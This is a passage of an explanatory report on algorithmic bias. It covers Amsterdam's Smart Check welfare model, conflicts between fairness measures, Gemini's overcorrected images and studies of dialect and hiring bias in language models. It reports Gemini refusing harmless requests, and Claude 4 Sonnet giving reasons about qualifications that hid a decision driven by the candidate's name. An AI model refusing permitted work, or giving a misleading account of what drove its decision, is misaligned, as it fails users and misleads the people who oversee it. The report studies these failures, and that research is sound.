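| Non-Western, investigation-worthy | 60 | 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.3 = 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, not investigation-worthy | 40 | 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.2 = 1.25 | 50 |
| Western, investigation-worthy | 40 | 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.2 = 1.25 | 50 |
| Western, not investigation-worthy | 60 | 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.3 = 0.83 | 50 |

After weighting, half of each group counts as worth investigating, so inputs that merely reveal a person's nationality are less useful to the model. Smart Check had no access to nationality, but the developers needed it to calculate the weights.

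Leaving the attribute out had not been enough, and Kamiran and Calders found the same in some of their experiments. In American census data, the gap between the shares of men and women predicted to have high incomes was 16.5 percentage points when the model was given people's sex and 16.7 points when it was not. In Dutch census data, where the model predicted who had a prestigious job, leaving out sex roughly halved the gap, from 34.9 points to 17.9.

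Reweighting makes labels equally common across groups in the training data, but the city wanted equal false positive shares in the model's output. The method doesn't take the model's errors into account, so the developers could only apply it and measure the result. It also cannot distinguish prejudice from a real difference between groups. If people who grew up abroad make more mistakes on Dutch forms, reweighting masks some of that difference in the training data, along with any unfairness in the labels.

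At first it seemed to work. People with Western and non-Western nationalities now had almost the same false positive share, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than the caseworkers. The city stated in the Algorithm Register that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process did on almost all sensitive characteristics. "Because it was fair … we could continue the process," de Koning recalled.

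But the developers had corrected only for nationality. Lighthouse Reports found that the reweighting widened the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents, whose rate was already higher, and other applicants. The city had not checked whether applicants had children. The reweighting also increased the difference in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, argued that a model could treat migrants fairly on average and still be unfair to migrant women, and that if the developers fixed that, it might be unfair to migrant women in certain postcodes. Bias becomes harder to detect as the groups get smaller. An auditor can only test groups that somebody has thought of and that contain enough people.

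### The 2023 pilot

In 2023 the city piloted the reweighted model on new applications, this time with real consequences. The pilot started in April according to openresearch.amsterdam, or in June according to Lighthouse Reports, and ended in August. The model processed nearly 1,600 applications.

The bias returned in the opposite direction. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were now more likely to be wrongly flagged than other applicants. The city had earlier found the same pattern among its caseworkers. Lighthouse Reports also found that the model increased the number of investigations, which the city had wanted to reduce, and was barely better than the old process at identifying applications that deserved investigation.

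The city's own account is more favorable. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the final evaluation found that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. It is hard to judge between the two accounts because they may rest on different comparisons. Lighthouse Reports states that the model completely replaced the caseworkers' screening, which left nobody to compare it with during the pilot, while the Pulitzer Center describes a person reviewing the same applications. The claims that the model was more accurate or less accurate than the old method are therefore both weak. The accounts are closer on bias, since de Koning conceded that the city could not "definitely" say the model did not discriminate.

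The team wanted about 12 more months to refine the model. In early November de Zwart formally advised the city to stop, arguing that officials had not shown that it was useful enough to justify the risk of automating unequal treatment. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The city council agreed to his decision the following April. The city estimates it spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 on Deloitte's work.

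### Known and unknown causes

The model probably flagged too many people at its threshold of 0.56 because more than half of the cases in its training data deserved investigation, which led it to overestimate how many ordinary applicants did. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have fixed this by raising the threshold.

Nobody has explained why the bias changed direction. The reweighting may have overcorrected, though it did not in the earlier tests. The 2023 applicants may also have differed from the people in the older files, as patients differed between hospitals in the chest X-ray research.

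The apparent bias may also have come from the employees who judged the flagged applications. An application counts as a false positive when an employee decides it did not deserve investigation, and the city had already admitted that this judgment was subjective. If employees cleared Dutch women more readily than foreign men, the figures would show a bias against Dutch women even if the model had none.

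Part of the reversal could also be chance. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, a relative difference of 22%. The *z* value from the American test for adverse impact would be about 1.4, too low for statistical significance. If both percentages were twice as high, *z* would be about 2.1 and the result would be significant. A 22% difference could therefore reflect real bias or chance, depending on how many mistakes the model made. A longer pilot could have settled this, but it would have exposed more applicants to a model that might be discriminating against them.

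The reporters had to trust the totals the city sent them, though they saw no sign of tampering. The city also could not recreate its original split between training and test data, and its new figures for the reweighted model differed somewhat from those in its bias report.

### Why fairness measures conflict

More time might have improved Smart Check, but it could not have made the model fair by every measure in the table. The reason is arithmetic. Call the base rate in a group *p*, so that in a group of *n* people, *p* × *n* have something wrong with their application. If the model catches a share *r* of them, it makes *r* × *p* × *n* correct flags. If a share *v* of all its flags are right, then each correct flag comes with (1 − *v*) ÷ *v* wrong ones. The false positive rate is the number of wrong flags divided by the (1 − *p*) × *n* people who did nothing wrong, and *n* cancels out:

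false positive rate = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − v) ÷ v] × r

If *v* and *r* are the same for two groups but *p* differs, the false positive rates must also differ, unless the model never flags anyone wrongly or catches nobody.

In the table for the first test, dividing each group's false positive share by its false positive rate gives the share that had done nothing wrong. The rest of the group is the base rate, which was about 47% for Dutch applicants and 59.7% for non-Dutch applicants. Both rates are close to the share in the training data and far above what caseworkers found in the general population, so they describe the city's test records, not all of Amsterdam's applicants. They also depend on the investigators' judgment, so if investigators were harsher on foreign applicants, part of the difference between the groups comes from that bias.

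If 60% of the model's flags had been right for both groups (*v* = 0.6) and it had caught half of the true cases in each (*r* = 0.5), the false positive rate would have been about 30% for Dutch applicants and 49% for non-Dutch applicants. Honest non-Dutch applicants would have been much more likely to face an investigation than honest Dutch applicants, even though a flag was equally likely to be right for either group.

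The city's chosen measure also has this problem. A model that wrongly flagged exactly 15% of each group would pass the city's test. But about 53% of the Dutch applicants in the records had done nothing wrong, compared with only 40% of the non-Dutch applicants, so the mistakes would fall on a smaller share of the non-Dutch group. Applicants who had done nothing wrong would have about a 28% chance of being flagged if they were Dutch and 37% if they were not.

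This conflict became famous through a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial score used in American criminal justice to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be rated high risk. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups, and other critics showed that the scores were calibrated. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, published the formula above and used it to show how both sides could be right. In the Florida county that ProPublica studied, the recorded reoffending rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so equally reliable ratings had to produce unequal error rates.

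*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved a similar result for scores without a threshold. Three conditions can all hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the predictions are perfect: the scores are calibrated in each group, people who have the outcome get the same average score in every group, and so do people who do not have it. The proof does not depend on how the scores are produced, so it applies to caseworkers and judges as much as to software.

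The theorem rules out exact equality on all the measures at once, but it allows a model to improve on several together. It therefore does not imply Lighthouse Reports' stronger conclusion that reducing bias by one definition "will always result in increased bias according to another". In the example with equal *v* and *r*, suppose the developers find better inputs that raise *v* from 0.6 to 0.8 for everyone. The false positive rates fall to about 11% and 19%, so the gap shrinks from 20 percentage points to 7, and no other measure in the formula becomes less equal.

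Small compromises can also bring the groups close together. If the model's flags were right 60% of the time for Dutch applicants and 65% for others, and it caught 35% and 30% of the faulty applications, the false positive rates would be about 21% and 24%, so all three gaps would be five points or less. The city would miss more faulty applications as a result.

Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, studied this kind of compromise systematically. When they allowed gaps of up to five points and the base rates differed by less than 20 points, many combinations of error rates were possible (Amsterdam's base rates differed by about 13 points). In Ukrainian school exam data, they found acceptable selections of pupils for a mathematics test, where rural and urban base rates differed by 12 points, but none for a German test, where they differed by 18.

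These results are limited because Bell and colleagues searched for acceptable selections using the known outcomes, which a city does not have when an application arrives. A fair selection may exist that no model could find from 15 facts about each applicant. *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility* (Hsu, Nandy and Mazumder, 2022) offers a more practical method, which adjusts a model's outputs after training. In their experiments, it improved three conflicting kinds of fairness at once with little loss of performance. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) also cites experiments on 18 real data sets in which the practical trade-offs were smaller than the theorem implies.

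Amsterdam could therefore have looked for a model with tolerable gaps on several measures instead of equality on one. It would still have had to decide how large a gap to tolerate, for which groups, and how many faulty applications it was willing to miss.

### Back to the caseworkers

When the city abandoned Smart Check, it returned to a process that its own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, thought the city had avoided this uncomfortable fact and called the choice "a bit like no decision". Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff, and observed that nobody had tried to correct the caseworkers' bias systematically.

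Shortly before Amsterdam stopped the project, the city's executive responded to an audit office review of how the city managed its algorithms. In Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), the executive agreed with the office that bias is at least as hard to detect in human decisions as in an algorithm. Smart Check is good evidence for this. The city measured its caseworkers' bias only because it wanted a benchmark for the model. It could also reweight the model's training data and test the result before using it on anyone, but no comparable procedure exists for caseworkers. The executive also accepted a recommendation to make decisions about the fairness of algorithms itself, and promised to discuss with the city council how far it could exclude bias and what trade-offs that involved.

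Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, already believed that the old process discriminated. "But we have always said that," she told the reporters. She and other advocates wished the city had paid more attention to benefits that lagged behind the cost of living and to the distrust welfare recipients faced. De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had never applied. Such a model would also make mistakes, and these might affect some groups more than others, but the people it wrongly flagged would be offered help instead of being investigated.

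The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare process. By June 2025 it had postponed the report several times.

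## Gemini's historically inaccurate images

Amsterdam changed its fraud model to stop it from wrongly flagging foreign applicants, and in the pilot the model was biased in the opposite direction. Google also overcorrected in February 2024, with a new feature that let its chatbot Gemini generate pictures of people. Image generators had tended to draw white people and, for most jobs, men, so Google had tuned Gemini to show a wider range. Gemini then drew racially diverse people in historical scenes where nearly everyone had been white, and it refused some harmless requests. Google switched off the pictures of people within about three weeks of launch. Later research found a way to reduce the historical errors, but how often a picture of "a judge" should show a woman can't be decided by factual accuracy alone.

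### The problem Google was trying to fix

Bloomberg's *Humans Are Biased. Generative AI Is Even Worse* (2023) examined 5,100 images made with Stable Diffusion, 300 for each of 14 jobs and three categories related to crime. Sorted by apparent gender, the images showed almost three men for every woman. Women made up about 3% of the pictured judges, compared with 34% of real judges in the United States. About 70% of the pictured fast-food workers had darker skin, although 70% of American fast-food workers are white. The images were closer to reality for chief executives and lawyers. More than 80% of those pictured had lighter skin, and more than 80% of Americans in those jobs are white. These comparisons are approximate because skin tone is only a rough guide to race.

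*Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues, 2022) reported an even larger gap for software developers. In the pictures, 99% of them were white, compared with 56% in the American workforce. The researchers classified the faces with CLIP, an image-recognition model that is also a component of Stable Diffusion, so the 99% may partly reflect CLIP's own associations.

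Commercial image generators still showed a gender skew in the summer of 2025. In *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models*, Contreras (2025) asked 13 of them for pictures of people in 75 jobs, without mentioning gender, and compared the results with American labour statistics.

| Type of job | Men in the US workforce | Men in the pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Typically male | 81.1% | 93.0% |
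| Neither | 49.8% | 68.3% |
| Typically female | 17.0% | 22.5% |

Contreras concludes that the generators amplify gender stereotypes, and that they drew fewer men in typically female jobs than the workforce contains. But on average they drew slightly more, a difference small enough to be chance. The generators therefore exaggerated the stereotype only for typically male jobs, and otherwise leaned towards men. Contreras works for the company that makes the testing software, and used language models to look up the labour statistics, but a human rater agreed with the software's judgment of gender on 135 of 140 pictures.

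The results also show that a balanced total can hide stereotyping. Overall, 47% of the people Runway's Gen-4 drew were men, but the share was 96% in typically male jobs and 4% in typically female ones. Amazon's Nova Canvas was the least stereotyped, with 64% men in typically male jobs and 37.5% in typically female ones. Contreras thinks its developers most likely achieved this by rewriting users' requests or filtering the pictures, though the test could not show how.

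Developers cannot count on newer models to solve the problem without such measures. *Newer Is Not Fairer* tested four successive versions of Stable Diffusion on 20 occupations and found that men made up 77%, 77%, 81% and 70% of the people depicted, from the oldest version to the newest. The newest version drew more women as teachers and social workers than the earlier ones, but 98% of its pilots were men, up from 80–88% in the earlier versions.

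### Adding words to the user's request

A diversity intervention is an added instruction or tuning that makes an image generator show people of varied race or gender. OpenAI introduced one for its generator DALL·E 2 in July 2022. According to OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*, the intervention was meant to reflect the diversity of the world's population, and it applied when someone asked for a person without specifying race or gender, as in "firefighter". In OpenAI's tests, users were 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds with the intervention than without it.

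OpenAI did not explain how the technique worked, but a user, Andy Baio, found a clue the same day. *A Sign That Spells* (Offert and Phan, 2022) describes how he gave DALL·E 2 the unfinished prompt "a sign that spells" and got pictures of people holding signs with words such as "woman", "black" and "Asian". Baio concluded that OpenAI's system was adding these words to the end of some prompts, and that the generator rendered them as the text of the sign. Jamie Simon, a Berkeley researcher quoted in a news report in the AI Incident Database, said that generated pictures rarely contain coherent text unless it is in the prompt. That makes Baio's explanation likely, though OpenAI had not confirmed it.

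Offert and Phan object that this technique "did not fix the model but the user". The model's picture of the world remained as white as before, and OpenAI could now sell access to it with less risk of embarrassment. The added words did change the results, however. Bianchi and colleagues found that DALL·E's pictures of people at work showed a range of skin tones and both genders, but that other stereotypes remained. When they asked for a disabled woman leading a meeting, the visibly disabled person in the picture appeared to be listening to somebody else. The researchers chose striking examples, which do not show how common such failures were.

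For the next version, OpenAI had ChatGPT rewrite requests before passing them to the image generator. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) explains that people in the early test pictures were mostly white, young and female, so the company tuned ChatGPT to describe more varied people when users had not specified these traits. OpenAI warned that automatic rewriting could change what a request meant. Early versions had sometimes added people to scenes or given human features to nonhuman things.

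OpenAI also measured how well several systems rewrote the requests that needed it. The one it launched, which relied only on ChatGPT's instructions, scored 64.0 on an internal scale. Adding a second language model trained for the task raised the score to 77.1, but OpenAI chose the simpler system partly because it was faster. How well a diversity intervention works therefore depends partly on how much delay and complexity the company will accept.

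### What happened in February 2024

Google added image generation to its chatbot at the beginning of February 2024, using the Imagen 2 model, and renamed the chatbot from Bard to Gemini a few days later. SiliconANGLE's *Google apologizes over Gemini image generation inaccuracies* (2024) recounts that users soon noticed it was adding racial diversity to historical scenes where it was inaccurate. Widely shared examples included Black and Asian people in Second World War German uniforms and non-white American Founding Fathers. Users also complained that Gemini would not draw white people when asked. Google disabled the generation of all images of people and apologised on 23 February.

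Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). He wrote that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people because its users come from all over the world. Someone who asks for football players, for example, probably does not want them all to be of one ethnicity. But the tuning did not account for requests where a range was clearly wrong, so the feature produced inaccurate historical pictures. The model had also become much more cautious over time than Google intended, and it refused harmless requests because it treated them as sensitive. Raghavan wrote that a request for "a Black teacher in a classroom" or "a white veterinarian with a dog" should produce exactly that.

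Raghavan doesn't say whether Google was also adding words to users' requests. Some users reported that it was, because when they questioned Gemini, it described inserting terms for ethnicity and gender. OpenAI's example makes this plausible, but a chatbot can invent an answer when asked about its hidden instructions, so these reports are weak evidence. The cause affects how much work a repair takes, because a company can edit a hidden instruction in minutes but has to tune the model again and repeat the tests to change what it learned in tuning.

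### Ideology, carelessness or a sound aim

Many critics blamed ideology. Elon Musk, who owned a competing AI company, accused Google of racist programming, and an American executive order against "woke AI" later cited the altered historical figures as an example. The refusals are the best evidence for this view. A system that draws a Black family on request but not a white one treats people differently by race, whatever its developers intended. Google said it had not wanted Gemini to refuse to depict any group, but a critic can reply that a company's priorities also determine which mistakes it looks for. Staff who worry only about showing too few people of colour may never test whether the system shows too many.

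Others attributed the images to poor engineering. Google co-founder Sergey Brin mainly blamed a lack of thorough testing. OpenAI had published its warning about rewritten requests four months earlier, and a tester would probably have found the problem in an afternoon by entering a few well-known historical scenes.

Google's explanation amounts to a third view, that the aim was sound but the tuning didn't account for context. Bloomberg's figures support the claim that there was a real problem to solve, since a generator also misrepresents the world if it is left uncorrected and only 3% of the judges in its pictures are women.

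An instruction to show diverse people can produce historical errors when it doesn't account for context, so Gemini's pictures alone don't show that anyone at Google wanted to rewrite history. DALL·E 3 also drew a racially diverse group of Founding Fathers when researchers added such an instruction. A reasonable aim combined with careless testing fits the evidence well, but this explanation doesn't address objections to the aim itself. Google had made a value choice about how its pictures should represent people, and users discovered that choice only when the pictures came out wrong.

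### Measuring the loss of accuracy

In *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) measured how much a diversity intervention reduces historical accuracy. They assembled 756 cases, 600 about race and 156 about gender. Each case named a historical event, a role people played in it and the groups actually present. A language model generated the events and identified the groups from Wikipedia articles. Two people checked 130 of the cases and judged about 93% of the labels correct.

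The researchers asked DALL·E 3 for pictures of these people, with and without an added diversity instruction. They could not test Gemini because Google had switched off its pictures of people. A program then assigned every face to one of seven racial groups, and the researchers calculated accuracy for each picture:

accuracy = groups correctly shown or correctly left out ÷ 7

Suppose everyone at an event was white, and the picture shows white, Black and East Asian people. The picture correctly includes white people and correctly leaves out four other groups, so it is right about five of the seven groups and scores 5 ÷ 7, or 71%.

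The researchers tried two diversity instructions. One asked for people "from diverse racial groups", and the other said that anyone could hold the role regardless of skin colour or race. They also tried three ways of restoring accuracy: prompting a language model to reason step by step about the request, prompting it to recall the relevant history, and giving it passages retrieved from Wikipedia.

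| Request to DALL·E 3 | Accuracy with "diverse racial groups" | Accuracy with "irrespective of race" |
|---|---|---|
| No diversity instruction | 64.9% | 64.9% |
| Diversity instruction | 56.6% | 56.4% |
| With step-by-step reasoning | 64.8% | 62.9% |
| With recalled facts | 66.1% | 60.9% |
| With retrieved facts | 68.6% | 69.5% |

The diversity instruction made pictures wrong about roughly 0.6 more of the seven groups on average. Adding retrieved facts while keeping the instruction more than reversed this loss of accuracy. Having the language model reason without those facts was less reliable. In one example, it correctly identified that only men had taken part in an event, then produced a plan to include women anyway because the instruction called for diversity.

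It is hard to tell from these percentages how inaccurate a picture looks. A picture of the all-white event that showed only Black people would still score 71%, because only two groups would be wrong. Tossing a coin for each group would score 50% on average, so 56% is a poor result. Even the best result, 69.5%, means about two groups are wrong in a typical picture, though the program that classified the faces may have caused some of those errors.

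The test also favours retrieval. Wan and colleagues found the facts with the same Wikipedia search method they had used to build the answer key, so the generator received information from the sources used to grade it. A company's system would have to find facts for requests nobody had prepared in advance. The gender figures are less dependable than the race figures, because the paper gives identical results for two different generators under one of the instructions.

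Even before the researchers added anything, DALL·E 3 showed an average of about 1.3 too many groups per picture. OpenAI's own rewriting of requests may explain part of this. If so, the first row of the table already reflects some diversity intervention, and the full loss of accuracy is larger than 8 points.

The researchers applied the diversity instruction to every event, including those where it made no sense. A product could instead add the instruction only when a request does not refer to a real historical group. That would still require some judgment about what the user wants. For example, the musical *Hamilton* deliberately casts actors of colour as the Founding Fathers, and someone designing a poster for a similar production would want images that depart from the historical record.

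### After the relaunch

Google began to restore Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people in late August 2024, first for paying users and with a newer model, Imagen 3. Tests of later models have found both the original skew and the overcorrection.

In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestrio (2026) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 in January 2026. Each model made 1,600 pictures from four requests, such as "a person, photorealistic", that gave no hint of gender, race or job.

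| | Google's model | OpenAI's model |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 93.7% | 29.4% |
| White | 95.9% | 96.9% |
| Black | 0% | 2.4% |
| Asian | 0% | 0.4% |

One of Google's models showed hardly any variety in the people it drew, two years after the company apologised for showing too wide a range. Small changes in wording had large effects on OpenAI's model, which drew men 99% of the time for "a human being" and only 27.5% of the time for "someone". Balestrio used the companies' APIs, so the results may not apply to the Gemini app, where Google can add its own instructions. Software also estimated the race of each face, and a separate measurement of skin colour found more variety in the pictures from Google's model than the racial categories suggest. But misclassification is unlikely to explain a figure of 96%.

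Explicit instructions can still push a model to the other extreme. In *Prompting Away Stereotypes?*, Raza, Powers and colleagues (2025) asked Google's Imagen 4 for pictures of a chief executive in an office, and all of them showed a white person. When they added an instruction to show diversity, none of them did. The share of women in its pictures of software engineers rose from zero to 90%. Given the same kind of instruction, DALL·E 3 produced a balanced mix of races for chief executives, but all of them were women. The exact figures mean little, because the study used only ten pictures for each combination of model and prompt, and the percentages leave out anyone who was not Asian, Black or white. But the swings are large enough to show that developers have poor control over how much diversity such an instruction produces.

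### What a picture of a judge should show

A picture of the signing of the American Declaration of Independence that includes a Black signatory is wrong, and a reference book can prove it. A picture of a Black woman as a judge isn't wrong, and neither is one of a white man, because both exist. Only the pattern across many pictures can be skewed. To correct it, a developer needs a target, and several are defensible:

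| Standard | Women in 100 pictures of a judge |
|---|---|
| None (Stable Diffusion in 2023) | 3 |
| Today's American judges | 34 |
| The world's population | about 50 |
| An equal split | 50 |

A newspaper editor who wants to show how the courts look now might use today's judges as the standard. This standard is useful because anyone can check it against published figures. Bloomberg used American statistics because much of the training material for image generators comes from the United States. But *Bias in Generative AI* (2024) points out that employment figures may themselves contain the bias people hope to correct.

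Most French judges are women, so a publisher in France might object to pictures that match American courts. A developer could avoid this by using figures from the user's own country. *BAFIS* (2026) took this approach when it compared five image generators with official German employment statistics. The developer would then have to find reliable figures for every occupation in every country, and guess which country each user has in mind. Users in a country with very few women judges would also see very few in the generated images, and someone campaigning for change there might consider that the worst result.

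In 2022, OpenAI's stated standard was the world's population, which suits a company that sells one product everywhere. This standard gives the same share of women as an equal split but a very different mix of races. Of 100 judges chosen to match where people live, about 59 would come from Asia, 19 from Africa, 9 from Europe, 8 from Latin America and the Caribbean, and 5 from North America and Oceania, a mix found in hardly any real court. OpenAI acknowledged in 2023 that its defaults might not match the population of any particular culture or region.

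An equal split appeals to people who care most about what viewers learn from pictures. Heather Hiles, who chaired Black Girls Code, told Bloomberg that people "learn from seeing or not seeing themselves that maybe they don't belong". A school that wants every pupil to be able to imagine becoming a judge has a good reason to prefer an equal split. But women make up only about 4% of American construction labourers, so showing them as half would mislead someone who wanted to know who works on building sites, though it would suit a recruitment campaign.

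An equal split also depends on how the developer divides people into racial groups. A third of the judges would be white with the three groups that Raza and colleagues counted, but only a seventh with the seven that Wan and colleagues used.

The choice of standard can reverse a ranking of image generators. Contreras's fairness score is highest for generators that draw equal numbers of men and women in every kind of job, and Nova Canvas came first. Measured against the American workforce, it did worse than the average generator. In typically male jobs, 64% of the people it drew were men, 17 percentage points below the real share, while the average generator was 12 points above it. In typically female jobs, its share of men was about 20 points too high, compared with about 5 for the average generator. Both calculations are correct, and more pictures or better labour statistics would not show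 which standard a company should use.

Developers can avoid part of the problem by letting users choose the details. Users can specify them in the prompt, as in "a woman judge in Nairobi", and OpenAI has proposed letting people customise how ChatGPT fills in what they leave out. Most people won't do this for every picture, so developers will still need a default. A company can at least publish the standard behind its default, so that outsiders can test whether its pictures meet it. In its 2024 explanation, Google mentioned only "a range of people", which is too vague to test.

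## Language models that judge job applicants and dialects

Bias in a language model that rates people is harder to spot than the errors in Gemini's images of the Founding Fathers, because each answer can look reasonable on its own. It shows up only when someone changes one detail about a person, asks again and compares the answers. Researchers who did this found that models that did well on simple bias tests still judged people by their dialect, name or college. They also found a fix for racial and gender bias that worked much better than telling the model to be fair.

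### One tweet in two dialects

Linguists study prejudice about speech with the matched guise technique, in which people hear recordings in two dialects and rate the speakers' character. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues adapted this technique for language models in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024). *Nature* published the final version as *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024).

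The researchers paired 2,019 tweets in African American English, a dialect associated with the descendants of enslaved African Americans, with translations into standard American English. One pair begins "I be so happy when I wake up" and "I am so happy when I wake up". They put each version into an unfinished sentence, such as "A person who says … tends to be", and recorded the probability the model assigned to various next words. If "lazy" is more probable after the African American English version, the model associates the dialect with laziness. The prompt doesn't mention race and the two versions mean the same thing, so the difference must come from the dialect.

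They tested 12 versions of five models, the newest being GPT-4. They also asked the models directly about African Americans. The table shows the five adjectives that three OpenAI models associated most strongly with each.

| Model | African Americans, named openly | Speakers of the dialect, race not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | aggressive, loud, radical, musical, lazy | dirty, ignorant, stupid, loud, lazy |
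| GPT-3.5 | brilliant, passionate, musical, imaginative, artistic | lazy, aggressive, dirty, rude, suspicious |
| GPT-4 | passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic, brilliant | suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude, ignorant |

The adjectives come from a series of studies of American stereotypes that began in 1933. In four of the five models, the open associations were more positive than any those studies recorded among people, while the associations with the dialect were more negative than any they recorded.

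The dialect also affected the models' decisions. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, the models convicted 68.7% of the time when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. When the prompt said that the defendant had committed murder, the models chose the death penalty over life imprisonment 27.7% of the time for African American English and 22.8% for standard English. They also linked African American English more with jobs such as cook or guard and less with professor or economist.

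Courts don't decide cases on tweets, so these percentages don't predict what would happen to real defendants, but they show that dialect alone can change a model's decision. To check whether the results simply reflect a bias against informal or incorrect writing, Hofmann and colleagues tested how the models react to other dialects and to other departures from standard English, and found that neither could adequately explain the results.

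### Why training removed only the open prejudice

OpenAI trained GPT-3.5, but not GPT-3, with human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer tunes the model towards the answers they prefer. On a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive), the adjectives for African Americans rose from −0.22 in GPT-3 to 1.05 in GPT-3.5. Those for speakers of the dialect went from −1.15 to −1.03, a change small enough to be due to chance. Larger models were better at processing the dialect but more prejudiced against its speakers.

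Hofmann and colleagues suggest that developers removed the racism they knew how to recognise. Developers filter openly racist text out of the training data, and human raters mark down racist answers. At the time, nobody was doing the same for prejudice against dialects. Kalluri said in Stanford HAI's *Covert Racism in AI* that "instead of steady improvement, the corporations are playing whack-a-mole".

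Feedback training may even add to the problem. Developers often use a reward model, which learns to predict people's ratings and then scores answers automatically. *Rejected Dialects* found that reward models matched human preferences about 4% less accurately on average for texts in African American English, and often scored these texts below equivalent ones in mainstream English. A language model tuned on those scores could learn the same preference.

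Models can also show open prejudice against groups that developers have paid less attention to. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) found that every model tested associated dialect speakers with negative adjectives, and that explicitly describing someone as a dialect speaker produced more bias than showing the model a text in dialect. This is the reverse of the American result. One possible reason is that American developers have worked much harder on how their models describe African Americans than on how they describe Bavarians.

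The models in the *Nature* study are now old, but Chowdhury Abdullah and Rita Orji of Dalhousie University have done a similar test of ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Their work won a best paper award at a conference on AI ethics in October 2026. They wrote 260 groups of sentences, each with the same meaning in four varieties of English: standard American, African American, standard Nigerian and Nigerian Pidgin. *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (Dalhousie News, 2026) reports that the models judged each writer as a possible tenant, neighbour and roommate, producing more than half a million scores for words such as "trustworthy" and "shady". The models associated different dialects with different stereotypes.

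The earlier design compared African American English with standard American English, which differ in both prestige and the assumed race of their speakers, so a gap between them could reflect either difference. Comparing Standard Nigerian English with Nigerian Pidgin helps to separate the two explanations, because they differ in prestige but are both Nigerian.

Abdullah told Smith (2026), in *Studying covert dialect bias of large language models*, that the bias lies in the probabilities of words and not in the text a model writes, so ordinary tests of outputs miss it. This also limits what the scores can prove, since a small change in probability may never change the word the model writes, and then no tenant loses a flat because of it. A small change matters more if a landlord's software ranks hundreds of applicants by score, because it can then move someone below the cut-off. Orji advises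 testing a model on the dialects its users speak before releasing it.

Companies that use AI for spoken interviews also have to check how it treats different accents. *Accent bias* (Schlosser, 2026) reports on a University of Washington study in which every speaker read the same script. Google's and OpenAI's models still gave Chinese and Nigerian speakers lower marks than American and British speakers.

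### When an instruction to be fair stops working

Employers are more likely to give a language model a CV than a tweet, and the simplest precaution against bias is to tell the model to ignore race and gender. Earlier researchers had found that such instructions nearly eliminated bias. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, reproduced that result and then showed that the instructions can easily fail.

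They used real CVs of people in information technology and changed only the name, to suggest a Black or white man or woman. Each model had to decide whether to interview the candidate. The researchers tried four anti-bias instructions, from a short reminder about discrimination law to a detailed set of principles for fair hiring, and averaged the results. They measured bias as a difference between interview rates:

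racial gap = interview rate with Black names − interview rate with white names

In the simple version of the test, the gap was below 2 percentage points in all four open models. The researchers then made the request more realistic by adding a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page, while keeping the anti-bias instructions. With details about Meta, Mistral Small's gap rose from 2 points to 11 in favour of Black candidates. The commercial models GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points.

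Asking the commercial models to explain their reasoning before answering removed the gap, but it returned when the researchers also told the models that only candidates in the top 10% should get an interview. Average gaps reached 12 points across all the conditions, and the gap was 15 points for one combination of model, company and instruction. An employer who tested one prompt and found no bias could therefore introduce it later with a change that seemed unrelated to race.

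Any gaps favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Meta's description of its culture praises diversity, which seemed a likely cause, but the gaps were about as large after the researchers deleted every phrase praising diversity. They did not find out what caused the preference.

The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias either. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the name changed. The reasoning did not mention race or gender in any of these cases. The model gave ordinary reasons about qualifications for both decisions, although the qualifications were identical. A recruiter who read one of these explanations would have no reason to object, and a regulator who checked only explanations would pass the system.

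Removing names from CVs would not have been enough to remove the bias. The researchers added membership of an alumni network to anonymous CVs, either from a historically Black institution (Howard or Morehouse) or from one where most students are white (Georgetown or Emory). The models favoured the candidates from Howard and Morehouse. This supports the Workday plaintiffs' argument that software can treat Morehouse as a proxy for race, although here the proxy helped the candidate.

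### Moving every candidate to the midpoint

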